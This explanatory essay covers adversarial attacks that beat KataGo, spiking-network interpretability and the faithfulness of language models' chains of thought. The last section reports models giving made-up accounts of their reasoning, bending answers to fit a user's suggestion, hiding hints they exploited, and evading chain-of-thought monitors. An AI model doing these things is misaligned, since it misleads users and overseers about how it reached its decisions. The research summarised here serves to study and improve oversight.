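After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The programs also had large gaps in their knowledge. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) found one in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

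Researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo for thousands of games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights and no special moves.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

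Researchers trained a second adversary against the corrected version of KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of a typical game that KataGo lost this way, its value network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture, so an operator watching it would have had almost no warning.

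Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 search visits per move are enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person, but with that much search it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary that beat KataGo was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. A single rating can't show this kind of weakness. *Opening strategies in the game of go* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. Under the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. But no set of ratings can describe KataGo's results, because it would have to be rated above the amateurs, the adversary above KataGo, and the amateurs above the adversary.

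Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method to beat several other leading programs.

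The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had trained only against KataGo and searched as though it were still playing KataGo. Pelrine could beat Leela Zero because he understood the weakness and could adapt to a different opponent. In this case, people could explain the adversary's strange strategy well enough to use it better than the adversary did.

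A program can therefore play far better than any person on average and still make mistakes that a novice could avoid. KataGo's training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that novices can easily learn to defend against the attack.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. Within months, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a defended version of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack.

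The developers continued to add such positions, but the weakness persisted. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 56% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits. Another adversary used a new attack to beat a version from December 2023. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit because it predicted that it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but won less often when KataGo searched more.

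Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against a series of attacks instead of a fixed collection of positions. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but the final adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. A newly trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

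All the adversaries from the nine rounds attacked a ring of stones, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person would see these as minor variations on one trick and find them equally easy to defend against. Training KataGo against one variation did not reliably help it defend against the next, which suggests that the network had learned particular examples rather than the general idea of a ring.

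For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble following stones all the way round a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at a professional level, but it also lost to attacks that used rings of stones.

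These defences did make attacks harder. The adversaries generally won less often when a defended program searched more, and Wang and colleagues think that much more such training might eventually make attacks impractical to find. But anyone who wants to use a program now needs to know which positions it still misjudges, and its results against ordinary opponents do not reveal them.

Since convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely reach positions that would expose a mistake it shares with them. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which may make the program more robust but would take more computing power.

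## Do brain-inspired chips decide more like brains?

The Defense Science Board named neuromorphic pattern recognition among the methods that may reach decisions differently from a human. This seems odd at first because neuromorphic systems are modelled on the nervous system, so one might expect them to reason more like people than other machines do.

Most computers keep memory and processor apart and spend much of their energy moving data between them. Neuromorphic chips place small memories beside many simple units, which communicate in brief pulses called *spikes*. A network of such units is called a *spiking neural network*. A unit sends nothing until it fires, which saves energy.

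An *event camera* applies the same principle to vision. An ordinary camera records every pixel at regular intervals, but each pixel of an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. A fixed event camera pointed at a parked car in steady light produces almost no output, so a machine that relies on it has different evidence from an operator who sees the car plainly on ordinary video.

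### Drones, research chips and data centres

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) calls Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 the most advanced neuromorphic processors. SpiNNcloud Systems sells SpiNNaker2, while Loihi 2 is a research processor. Loihi 2 draws 2.26 watts, compared with 700 watts for Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, and performs about 2.7 times as many operations for the same energy. But the H100 performs over 100 times as many operations per second.

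As of April 2026, Katti and colleagues expected the first practical uses to be in sensors and small robots, which need quick responses and have little power. Their examples were still demonstrations. In one, an earlier Loihi chip controlled an insect-sized drone. In another, a SpiNNaker system modelled on ant navigation identified routes through vegetation.

Larger machines exist, including the billion-neuron Hala Point and Darwin Monkey. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no current neuromorphic chip can run a language model as large as those leading companies use. The largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists neuromorphic glasses, health monitors and brain stimulators as aims for the next five years, but warns that such aims may be too optimistic.

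### Four steps to a spike

The most common spiking unit is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit. It adds up its inputs in a running total called the *potential*, which leaks away over time:

new potential = retention × old potential + weighted input

When the potential reaches a threshold, the unit fires and its potential drops. Suppose a unit retains 90% of its potential at each step, receives an input of 0.3 per step and has a threshold of 1. Its potential is 0.3 after the first step, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.57 after the second and 0.81 after the third. At the fourth step it reaches 1.03 and the unit fires. With an input of 0.6, the unit would fire at the second step. With an input of 0.09, it would never fire, because its potential would level off just below 0.9, where the leak almost equals the input.

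The time of a spike can therefore show how strong an input was. A unit can also respond to the timing of the spikes it receives. Suppose two spikes each add 0.6 to the same unit. If they arrive one step apart, the potential reaches 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14 and the unit fires. If they arrive four steps apart, more of the first spike's contribution leaks away, so the potential reaches only 0.99 and the unit does not fire, even though the total input is the same.

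Spiking makes a network's decision harder to interpret. For one image, an ordinary layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers. A spiking layer of the same size running for 100 steps produces 100,000 yes-or-no values, and their order can matter. Even a complete record of the spikes at one moment omits each unit's potential. Two units may both be silent, one with a potential of 0.81 and the other with a potential of 0, but an input of 0.3 will make only the first fire.

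Many spiking networks make little use of this, however. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze, 2026), the network receives the same image for 100 steps, so the timing of its spikes cannot reflect any change in the scene.

### An ordinary network in pulses

Training a spiking network by gradient descent is difficult because a spike is all or nothing. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves every spike where it was, so the slope of the loss is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the weight. Engineers commonly work around this in two ways.

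One is to train the network with a *surrogate gradient*. The units still fire abruptly, but when the training program calculates the slopes, it treats each abrupt step as a smooth curve.

The other is *conversion*, in which engineers train an ordinary network and copy its weights into a spiking one. This works because a spiking unit's firing rate can represent an ordinary unit's output. For example, suppose a unit has no leak and subtracts 1 from its potential each time it fires. With a steady input of 0.3, it fires at steps 4, 7 and 10, or 3 times in 10 steps. It never fires if the input is negative. For inputs up to 1, its firing rate therefore matches max(0, x), the rule ordinary units use.

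A network converted to spikes runs on different hardware from the original (Marr's implementation level) but carries out nearly the same procedure (his algorithmic level). If the original identifies cows by the grass behind them, the spiking copy should too. Training a spiking network directly with surrogate gradients allows more freedom, since the network can learn to use the timing of spikes. But training still minimises a loss, so the network can still learn shortcuts.

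Some spiking networks learn by rules closer to biology. With *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, for example, the strength of a connection changes according to when its two units fire. Bazhenov and colleagues list a 2015 network trained this way that read 95.0% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with over 99% for spiking networks trained by backpropagation. Such rules could lead to different strategies, though not necessarily human ones. Loihi and SpiNNaker can learn on the chip, but Katti and colleagues say most neuromorphic processors run models trained on other hardware.

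Engineers can also copy a brain's wiring directly. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes a project that mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. This arguably resembles a brain more than a converted image classifier does. But even if it reproduced the fly's decisions perfectly, an operator could not predict them by imagining what a person would do.

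### Do spiking networks make human mistakes?

Nobody appears to have published an error-consistency test that compares spiking networks with people image by image. The nearest evidence comes from CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network that feeds activity back through its layers as well as forward. Researchers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. *Beyond accuracy* found that it behaved much like a standard ResNet-50 and failed to reproduce important features of human responses. CORnet-S does not use spikes, so this shows only that modelling a network on the brain is not enough to give it human errors.

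Spiking networks share at least one weakness with ordinary image classifiers. When Papadopouli (2026), in *Rare Events, Real Signals*, tested a spiking version of ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, the network's accuracy fell.

The most direct comparison with people is more favourable. In *A temporal neural network model for object recognition*, Heidari-Gorji, Zabbah and Ebrahimpour (2018) modified a spiking model of vision to gather evidence over time until it reached a threshold. The new model tracked human accuracy more closely than the earlier version and predicted how long people took to choose. Both models used spikes, so the improvement must have come from something else in the design. A model can also have similar accuracy to people and still make different errors.

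People generally recognise objects more accurately when they have more time, and networks without spikes can show the same pattern. *SATBench* (Subramanian, 2022) compared 148 people with four networks that can vary how much they compute for each image, with the number of calculations standing in for time. One type, the cascaded network, was a promising model of human reaction times.

Other brain-like properties can be added to ordinary networks. In the brain, only a small share of neurons is active at once. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) imitated this by keeping only the strongest 10% or 20% of responses in already trained networks. In the cue-conflict test, the networks then chose shape over texture much more often, as people do. This is good evidence that borrowing from the brain can change which features a network uses, but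 the change was to the procedure and required no neuromorphic chip.

### Models built to choose like people

A spiking network might decide more like people if its designers aimed for that. Jaffard, Mezzadri and colleagues note in *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) that designers usually have other aims. They built a spiking network to reproduce both people's choices and their reaction times.

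Ninety-nine students had to learn which cartoon rockets could reach the moon. The rockets varied in four features, including head shape and number of flames, but only one feature determined the answer. Students had five seconds per rocket and practised until they got 15 in a row right.

The model has one input unit for each of the eight possible features and one output unit for each answer. An input unit fires at random moments if its feature is present. The first output unit to reach a threshold number of spikes determines the choice, and the time it takes is the reaction time. A higher threshold makes the model slower but bases the choice on more evidence.

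During learning, each output unit shifts its weight towards the features that best predict its answer. A feature's share of the weight is proportional to e^(ηG), where G is a running score of how useful the feature has been and η is the learning rate. If η is 1 and the relevant feature's score is 4 points higher than each of the other seven, it gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 7), or about 89% of the weight.

Jaffard and colleagues estimated a learning rate and a threshold for each student. Simulations with these values gave answer times similar to those of the students they plotted, though more regular. The model sometimes made fewer mistakes than the students. It rarely errs once most of the weight is on the right feature, whereas a student who knows the rule can still get distracted.

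This shows that a spiking network can imitate some aspects of human decisions on a simple task. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict people's decisions, because the researchers estimated its settings from the same answers they compared it with. They also gave the model the rocket's features directly, so it doesn't show how people perceive them.

The model's resemblance to people may not depend on spikes, either. Psychologists have long described decisions with the *drift diffusion model*, in which a noisy total of evidence rises until it reaches a threshold. Jaffard and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their network produces choices and reaction times similar to those of a version of this model. An ordinary computer could run the drift diffusion equations and produce much the same behaviour without spiking units.

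### A separate pathway for each answer

Bazhenov and colleagues used ideas from biology to make decisions easier to trace. In their network, an image first passes through shared convolutional layers. It then enters a set of separate pathways, one for each possible answer, with no connections between them. For each training image, the loss is

log(total activity) − log(activity in the correct pathway)

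If the total activity is 10, the loss is 0.22 when 8 of it is in the pathway for the right answer and 1.61 when only 2 is. Training lowers the loss, so it concentrates activity in that pathway.

Separating the pathways barely reduced accuracy. On handwritten digits, the divided network scored 98.15%, compared with 98.18% for a fully connected one with standard training. On CIFAR-10, the paper's tables list 82.7% and 82.8%, although its introduction lists about 66%. If one pathway keeps making mistakes, engineers can find it and retrain it without changing the others.

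Bazhenov and colleagues seem to overstate when they call such a network highly transparent. When it labels a picture "cow", an engineer can see that the cow pathway was active, but the label already implied that. The engineer still does not know whether the pathway responded to the animal or to the grass, because the shared layers had mixed the pixels into features. The separation between pathways also comes from the wiring and the loss, which they applied to an ordinary network before converting it to a spiking one, and they tested the spiking version in simulation.

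Their biological model was the insect nervous system, where separate circuits handle different behaviours, which they contrast with the densely connected mammalian cortex. Separate pathways may make a network easier to audit, but they also make it less like a human brain.

### Explaining a network of spikes

Some explanation methods use the timing of spikes directly. A *spike activation map* highlights the parts of an image that matter at each moment, based on the intervals between each unit's spikes. A unit whose spikes are close together gets a high score. The method needs no gradients, but Papadopouli notes that it scores units individually.

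Papadopouli looked instead for *functional ensembles*, groups of units that tend to fire together. The spiking ResNet-18 processed 10,000 test images for four time steps each, so every unit had a record of 40,000 time steps. A unit's ensemble is made up of the units in the previous layer that spiked at the same time as it did much more often than expected by chance.

Most units stayed almost silent until an unusually large part of their ensemble fired together, and then their chance of firing rose steeply. Spikes reliably indicated the image's category only during these rare events, so someone who looked at average activity could miss them. The number of ensemble members that fired predicted a unit's response about as well as their identities did.

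Papadopouli found the same flat-then-rising curve in recordings from the visual cortex of mice, but does not claim that the two systems match exactly. The curve has the same form as max(0, x), so it does not distinguish a spiking network from an ordinary one. The findings are also only correlations, because Papadopouli has yet to test how changing an ensemble's activity affects the network's decisions.

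*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee for much simpler networks. The weights in these networks can only be 0 or 1, or in some versions −1, 0 or 1. Each unit either fires or does not at each step, so a logical formula can specify exactly when it will fire. Together, these formulas form a causal model of the network.

Kar and colleagues used this model to find sets of pixels that guarantee the network's output, whatever the values of the other pixels. Suppose pixels A, B, C and D are all on, and a unit fires when at least two of A, B and C are on. The search starts with all four pixels and checks one at a time whether each can be left out. It drops A because the remaining pixels still guarantee a spike. It then keeps B and C, because leaving out either would remove that guarantee, and drops D, which isn't connected to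 the unit. The resulting explanation is B and C, although A and B would have been equally valid.

A logic solver, a program that checks whether a statement holds in every possible case, carries out these tests. On networks that distinguished three digits, the first version of the search took 6 to 11 hours on average, while a version that handled arithmetic directly took 3 to 8 minutes. The faster version took between 16 minutes and an hour on networks that read all ten digits.

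Kar and colleagues compared the results of their logical method with those of SHAP, a feature attribution method that scores each pixel's contribution without looking inside the network. Between 37% and 57% of the pixels SHAP rated as relevant had no connection to the rest of the network, so they could not have affected its decision. The lowest figure required a million samples. The exact percentages depend on the score at which a pixel counts as relevant, but rating any unconnected pixel as relevant is a clear error, which the logical method cannot make.

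Its explanations are still hard to use. For the ten-digit networks, they averaged 280 to 437 of the image's 784 pixels. An operator could be certain that those pixels determined the answer without knowing what pattern the network had found in them.

The tests also used very small networks, with a single hidden layer of 8 to 128 units, and the ten-digit versions read only 85% to 92% of digits correctly. Kar and colleagues kept the search manageable by using units that do not leak and by not encoding information in the timing of spikes. They expect the approach to extend to other ways of encoding images, but more time steps would make explanations much harder to find.

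## Can a language model tell us how it reached its answer?

An operator can ask a language model why it made a decision, which is impossible with an image classifier or a Go program. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. If it recorded how the model reached its answer, operators could find out by reading it.

A language model writes its reasoning the same way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a next word that fits what came before. Its training text contains many worked solutions, so it can write a convincing one without having carried out the steps it describes, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1 in an addition problem. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the decision. An explanation may not be faithful even if it is sensible and the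 answer is correct.

### A real square root and an invented cosine

Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote three chains of thought. In the first, it had to find the square root of 0.64. The trace showed that it computed the square root of 64 on the way, as its written steps implied. When the researchers added a user's suggested answer and varied it, the model still got 8 for that step and reached the right result.

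In the second example, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. The model's explanation described using a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. The answer was probably a guess, but the tracing method misses much of a model's activity, so it could have missed a rough calculation.

In the third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5. This time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model put the cosine at about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. According to the trace, the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get a cosine that fit. To the user, the reply would have looked like independent confirmation of their own answer.

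When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for 4, 5 and division by 5, the model's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. These results are good causal evidence, but only for a few somewhat artificial prompts, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they might find. The trace also did not show why the model used the user's answer at all.

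### Planting a hint

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its explanation omits something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer but its chain of thought never mentions the hint, the explanation is probably incomplete.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which gave models cues such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

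In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the amount of detail was not a sign that an explanation was complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

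Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Across five kinds of hint, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader standard. The table shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of judge. In the third column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. In the fourth, a program accepted any chain of thought with a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and three other models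 judged the rest.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
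| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then claims to have reached the same answer independently would pass the phrase search but could fail the other test. It is therefore misleading to quote a single acknowledgement rate for a model without saying who judged it and how.

The lowest rate in the table may also be too low. Young counted every switch to the suggested answer as an effect of the hint, but a model can change its answer for other reasons when the prompt changes. The hint about an earlier conversation was followed by a switch in only 650 of 5,976 attempts, or 11%. If many of those switches had other causes, the model often had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

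An operator who sees only the final answer learns much less. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply will omit most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint.

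### Unfaithful or incomplete?

A chain of thought reduces a vast number of simultaneous calculations to a few sentences, so it has to leave something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint experiments wrongly count this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. An explanation might omit the hint and still describe steps that helped produce the answer.

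Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test because they never mentioned the hint, and replaced each one with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the written steps had contributed to those answers. A hint towards answer B might, for example, lead the model to write down a fact that favours B, and that fact might then lead it to choose B. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the hints' influence passed through the written steps in this way.

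*Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to investigate a hint's effect on a model's reasoning by rerunning the model from different points in its chain of thought. The hint could cause one badly flawed step or slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. The second would be much harder for a reader to spot.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked models the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, a small model called gemma-3-4b-it had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as evidence that its omissions were mostly due to incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, and an operator who reads one explanation would usually not see the hint mentioned. For hints in tags or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

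Their distinction matters for deciding whether a chain of thought contains any useful information. It matters less to an operator who wants to know what would change the decision, because the operator can't learn that from an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor, even if everything in it is true.

### When a model has to write its steps down

Written steps should be more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base this argument on how transformers work. As a transformer produces each word, information moves from its lower layers to its higher ones. A result that forms in a high layer can return to a low layer only if the model writes it down, which makes it part of the input for the next word. The written steps therefore serve as the model's working memory.

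If a model's layers could carry out at most three steps in a row, the model could answer a three-step question without writing anything, so any explanation it gave would be optional. For a ten-step question, it would have to write down intermediate results at least three times, so some of the real computation would appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read this text, because models learn from human language and tend to use words as people do.

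A model that needs its chain of thought to reach an answer has to write down the results it will use later, but not everything that influenced them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives an example from medical diagnosis. The model Qwen3-8B needed its chain of thought to reach the answer on difficult cases. The patient's sex strongly influenced its diagnoses, but it almost never mentioned this. Sex can be a legitimate reason to favour one diagnosis over another, but a doctor reading the steps usually would not have known that it had played a part.

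Training can also make the steps less informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers reward a model only for correct answers, its chain of thought may drift away from readable language. If developers reward it for steps that look good, the text may become a less accurate guide to how the model decides.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

Models carry out some short chains of reasoning without writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it produced "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model produced "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a two-step method and a one-step association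 at the same time.

Some newer designs let models do much more reasoning without writing it down. The model feeds its internal numbers back through its layers instead of turning an intermediate result into words. In a *looped transformer*, the same layers run several times before the model writes a word. If each run could carry out three steps, the model could answer the ten-step question in four runs without writing any intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

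Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped transformers in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts worried mainly that other companies might follow OpenAI's example, take the technique further, and build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

In a safety document that Gizmodo quoted in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its tests had found a "substantial decrease" in how well people and programs could monitor Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. It also said that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI had seen no evidence of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. These findings do not establish that looping caused the decrease. Tests in which a model tries to hide its reasoning reveal little about how fully it explains an ordinary decision.

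### Training a model to describe itself

Models that do not reliably explain themselves may be trainable to do so, but researchers first need explanations that they know to be true. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained these by experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They asked Qwen3-8B questions with and without a hint, recorded whether its answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to report the result.

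On new questions, the trained copy correctly reported both whether the answer would change and what it would become 83.4% of the time. An untrained Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a different model trained on the same reports about Qwen3-8B, was right 58.1% of the time. A harder task was predicting the effect of replacing part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity. The trained copy was right 64.0% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%, and the untrained model 5.0%.

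Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but a similar model may be able to describe them equally well. When models learned to describe what kinds of text activated the features of Llama-3.1-8B, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2. The reports about hints are also limited, because a model that correctly reports "without the hint, the answer would change to B" has identified an influence on its decision but has not described the steps between the hint and the answer.

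Training a model to explain its behavior can also change that behavior, so the explanations it learns may be accurate only for the model as it was before training. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, and researchers train it to report that the hint changes its answer. If the training also makes it answer B in both cases, that report is now false.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations keep up with changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for straying too far from that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's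 role. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more and its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

These percentages cover only the cases where the two explanations differed, so they are not overall accuracy rates. But they suggest that a report can reflect changes in a model's behaviour even when nobody has updated the training examples.

Guo and colleagues then looked for a shared cause of the model's answers and explanations by copying internal activity from one question to another. Copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The researchers do not claim that the model is aware of itself or has access to all its computations.

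### Does the report come from the decision?

A model's report about its reasoning can be accurate for the wrong reason. A model that chooses cheap washing machines might correctly report that price matters by guessing from what most people care about, without drawing on whatever produced its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) prevented such guesses by using invented characters with random preferences.

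Each character weighed five attributes, such as price and noise. A simplified character might give price a weight of −60 and noise a weight of −100. A machine 20% of the way up the price range and 80% of the way up the noise range scores −60 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.8 = −92. One that is 90% of the way up for price and 10% for noise scores −64, so the character prefers it.

Atkinson and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters, but never on explanations. In a separate conversation, they asked it what weights it had used in choosing. Early in training, its choices already fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported fitted those implied by its choices poorly (0.25). Later, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so the model had learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose.

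To test whether the reports came from the same source as the choices, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the model. Both members of each pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers then measured how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity. Because the two groups' scores overlapped, the test can distinguish groups of models but cannot confirm that a particular model's reports and choices share a source. The preferences were also far simpler than the reasons behind most real decisions.

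Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested self-report more directly by altering the internal activity of eight models and asking them whether anything had changed. Some runs had no alteration, so always answering "yes" would not improve a model's score. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones at almost exactly chance level (AUC about 0.5007).

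However, the internal activity of two of the models contained information about the alteration, which a simple probe detected with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained to report such alterations identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones in a test with new alterations. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration.

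Ferrara tested models with at most 15 billion weights, so the result may not apply to larger ones. Ferrara cites an earlier experiment in which a large model sometimes detected a concept that a researcher had inserted, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Detecting an artificial change is also a different task from explaining a decision, and ordinary training does little to teach a model to detect such changes.

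A model may be able to put only some of its internal activity into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for that part with a tool called the Jacobian lens. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens identifies concepts the model is ready to express by measuring how a pattern of activity affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations it finds the J-space, and argue that they also support deliberate reasoning, while most other processing remains inaccessible.

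The commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. This may be related to a finding by Atkinson and colleagues. In their accurate reporters, layer 38 of 64 mattered most for both choosing and reporting, while in the inaccurate ones, choosing depended most on layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model can only report preferences that it stores early enough for later layers to put into words. If so, the Jacobian lens might help researchers work out which parts of a decision a model could describe, though not whether a particular description is true.

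### People misreport their reasons too

People often give mistaken explanations of their own choices. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers tended to choose the rightmost pair, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position had influenced them. Ferrara also mentions experiments in which people failed to notice that someone had secretly swapped what they had chosen for something else.

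Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also compares models with people, who cannot report some of their own mental processes at all. A person can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how their brain adjusts their posture. Misreporting one's reasons is therefore not a fault unique to machines, and an operator who demands an account of every influence on a model's answer is asking for more than a human colleague could provide.

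The comparison with the shoppers fits a chain of thought less well. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its steps before it answers and may need them to reach the answer. A chain of thought is more like the written working for long division, which can contain mistakes and omissions but is part of how the person gets the result.

Shared experience helps people recognise one another's mistakes and doubt one another's explanations. Someone who has picked the last item in a row for no good reason can suspect that a colleague did the same, even if the colleague gives a reason. They have no shared experience to draw on when a model explains its answer.

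Researchers can check a model's account of its reasoning in ways that are impossible with a person's. Ferrara points out that no experimenter can set a particular representation in someone's brain and then ask about it. Researchers can do this with a model, compare its report with the change they made, and use the result to train the model to report more accurately.

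## Are larger networks becoming more like people?

Much of the evidence that machines reason unlike people comes from small or older networks, so the difference might shrink as networks grow. Some researchers argue that capable networks are already converging on similar representations, the patterns of numbers that stand for an input or an idea. Marr's middle level of description includes both a representation and the procedure that uses it, so two systems could represent a chessboard in the same way and still choose their moves differently.

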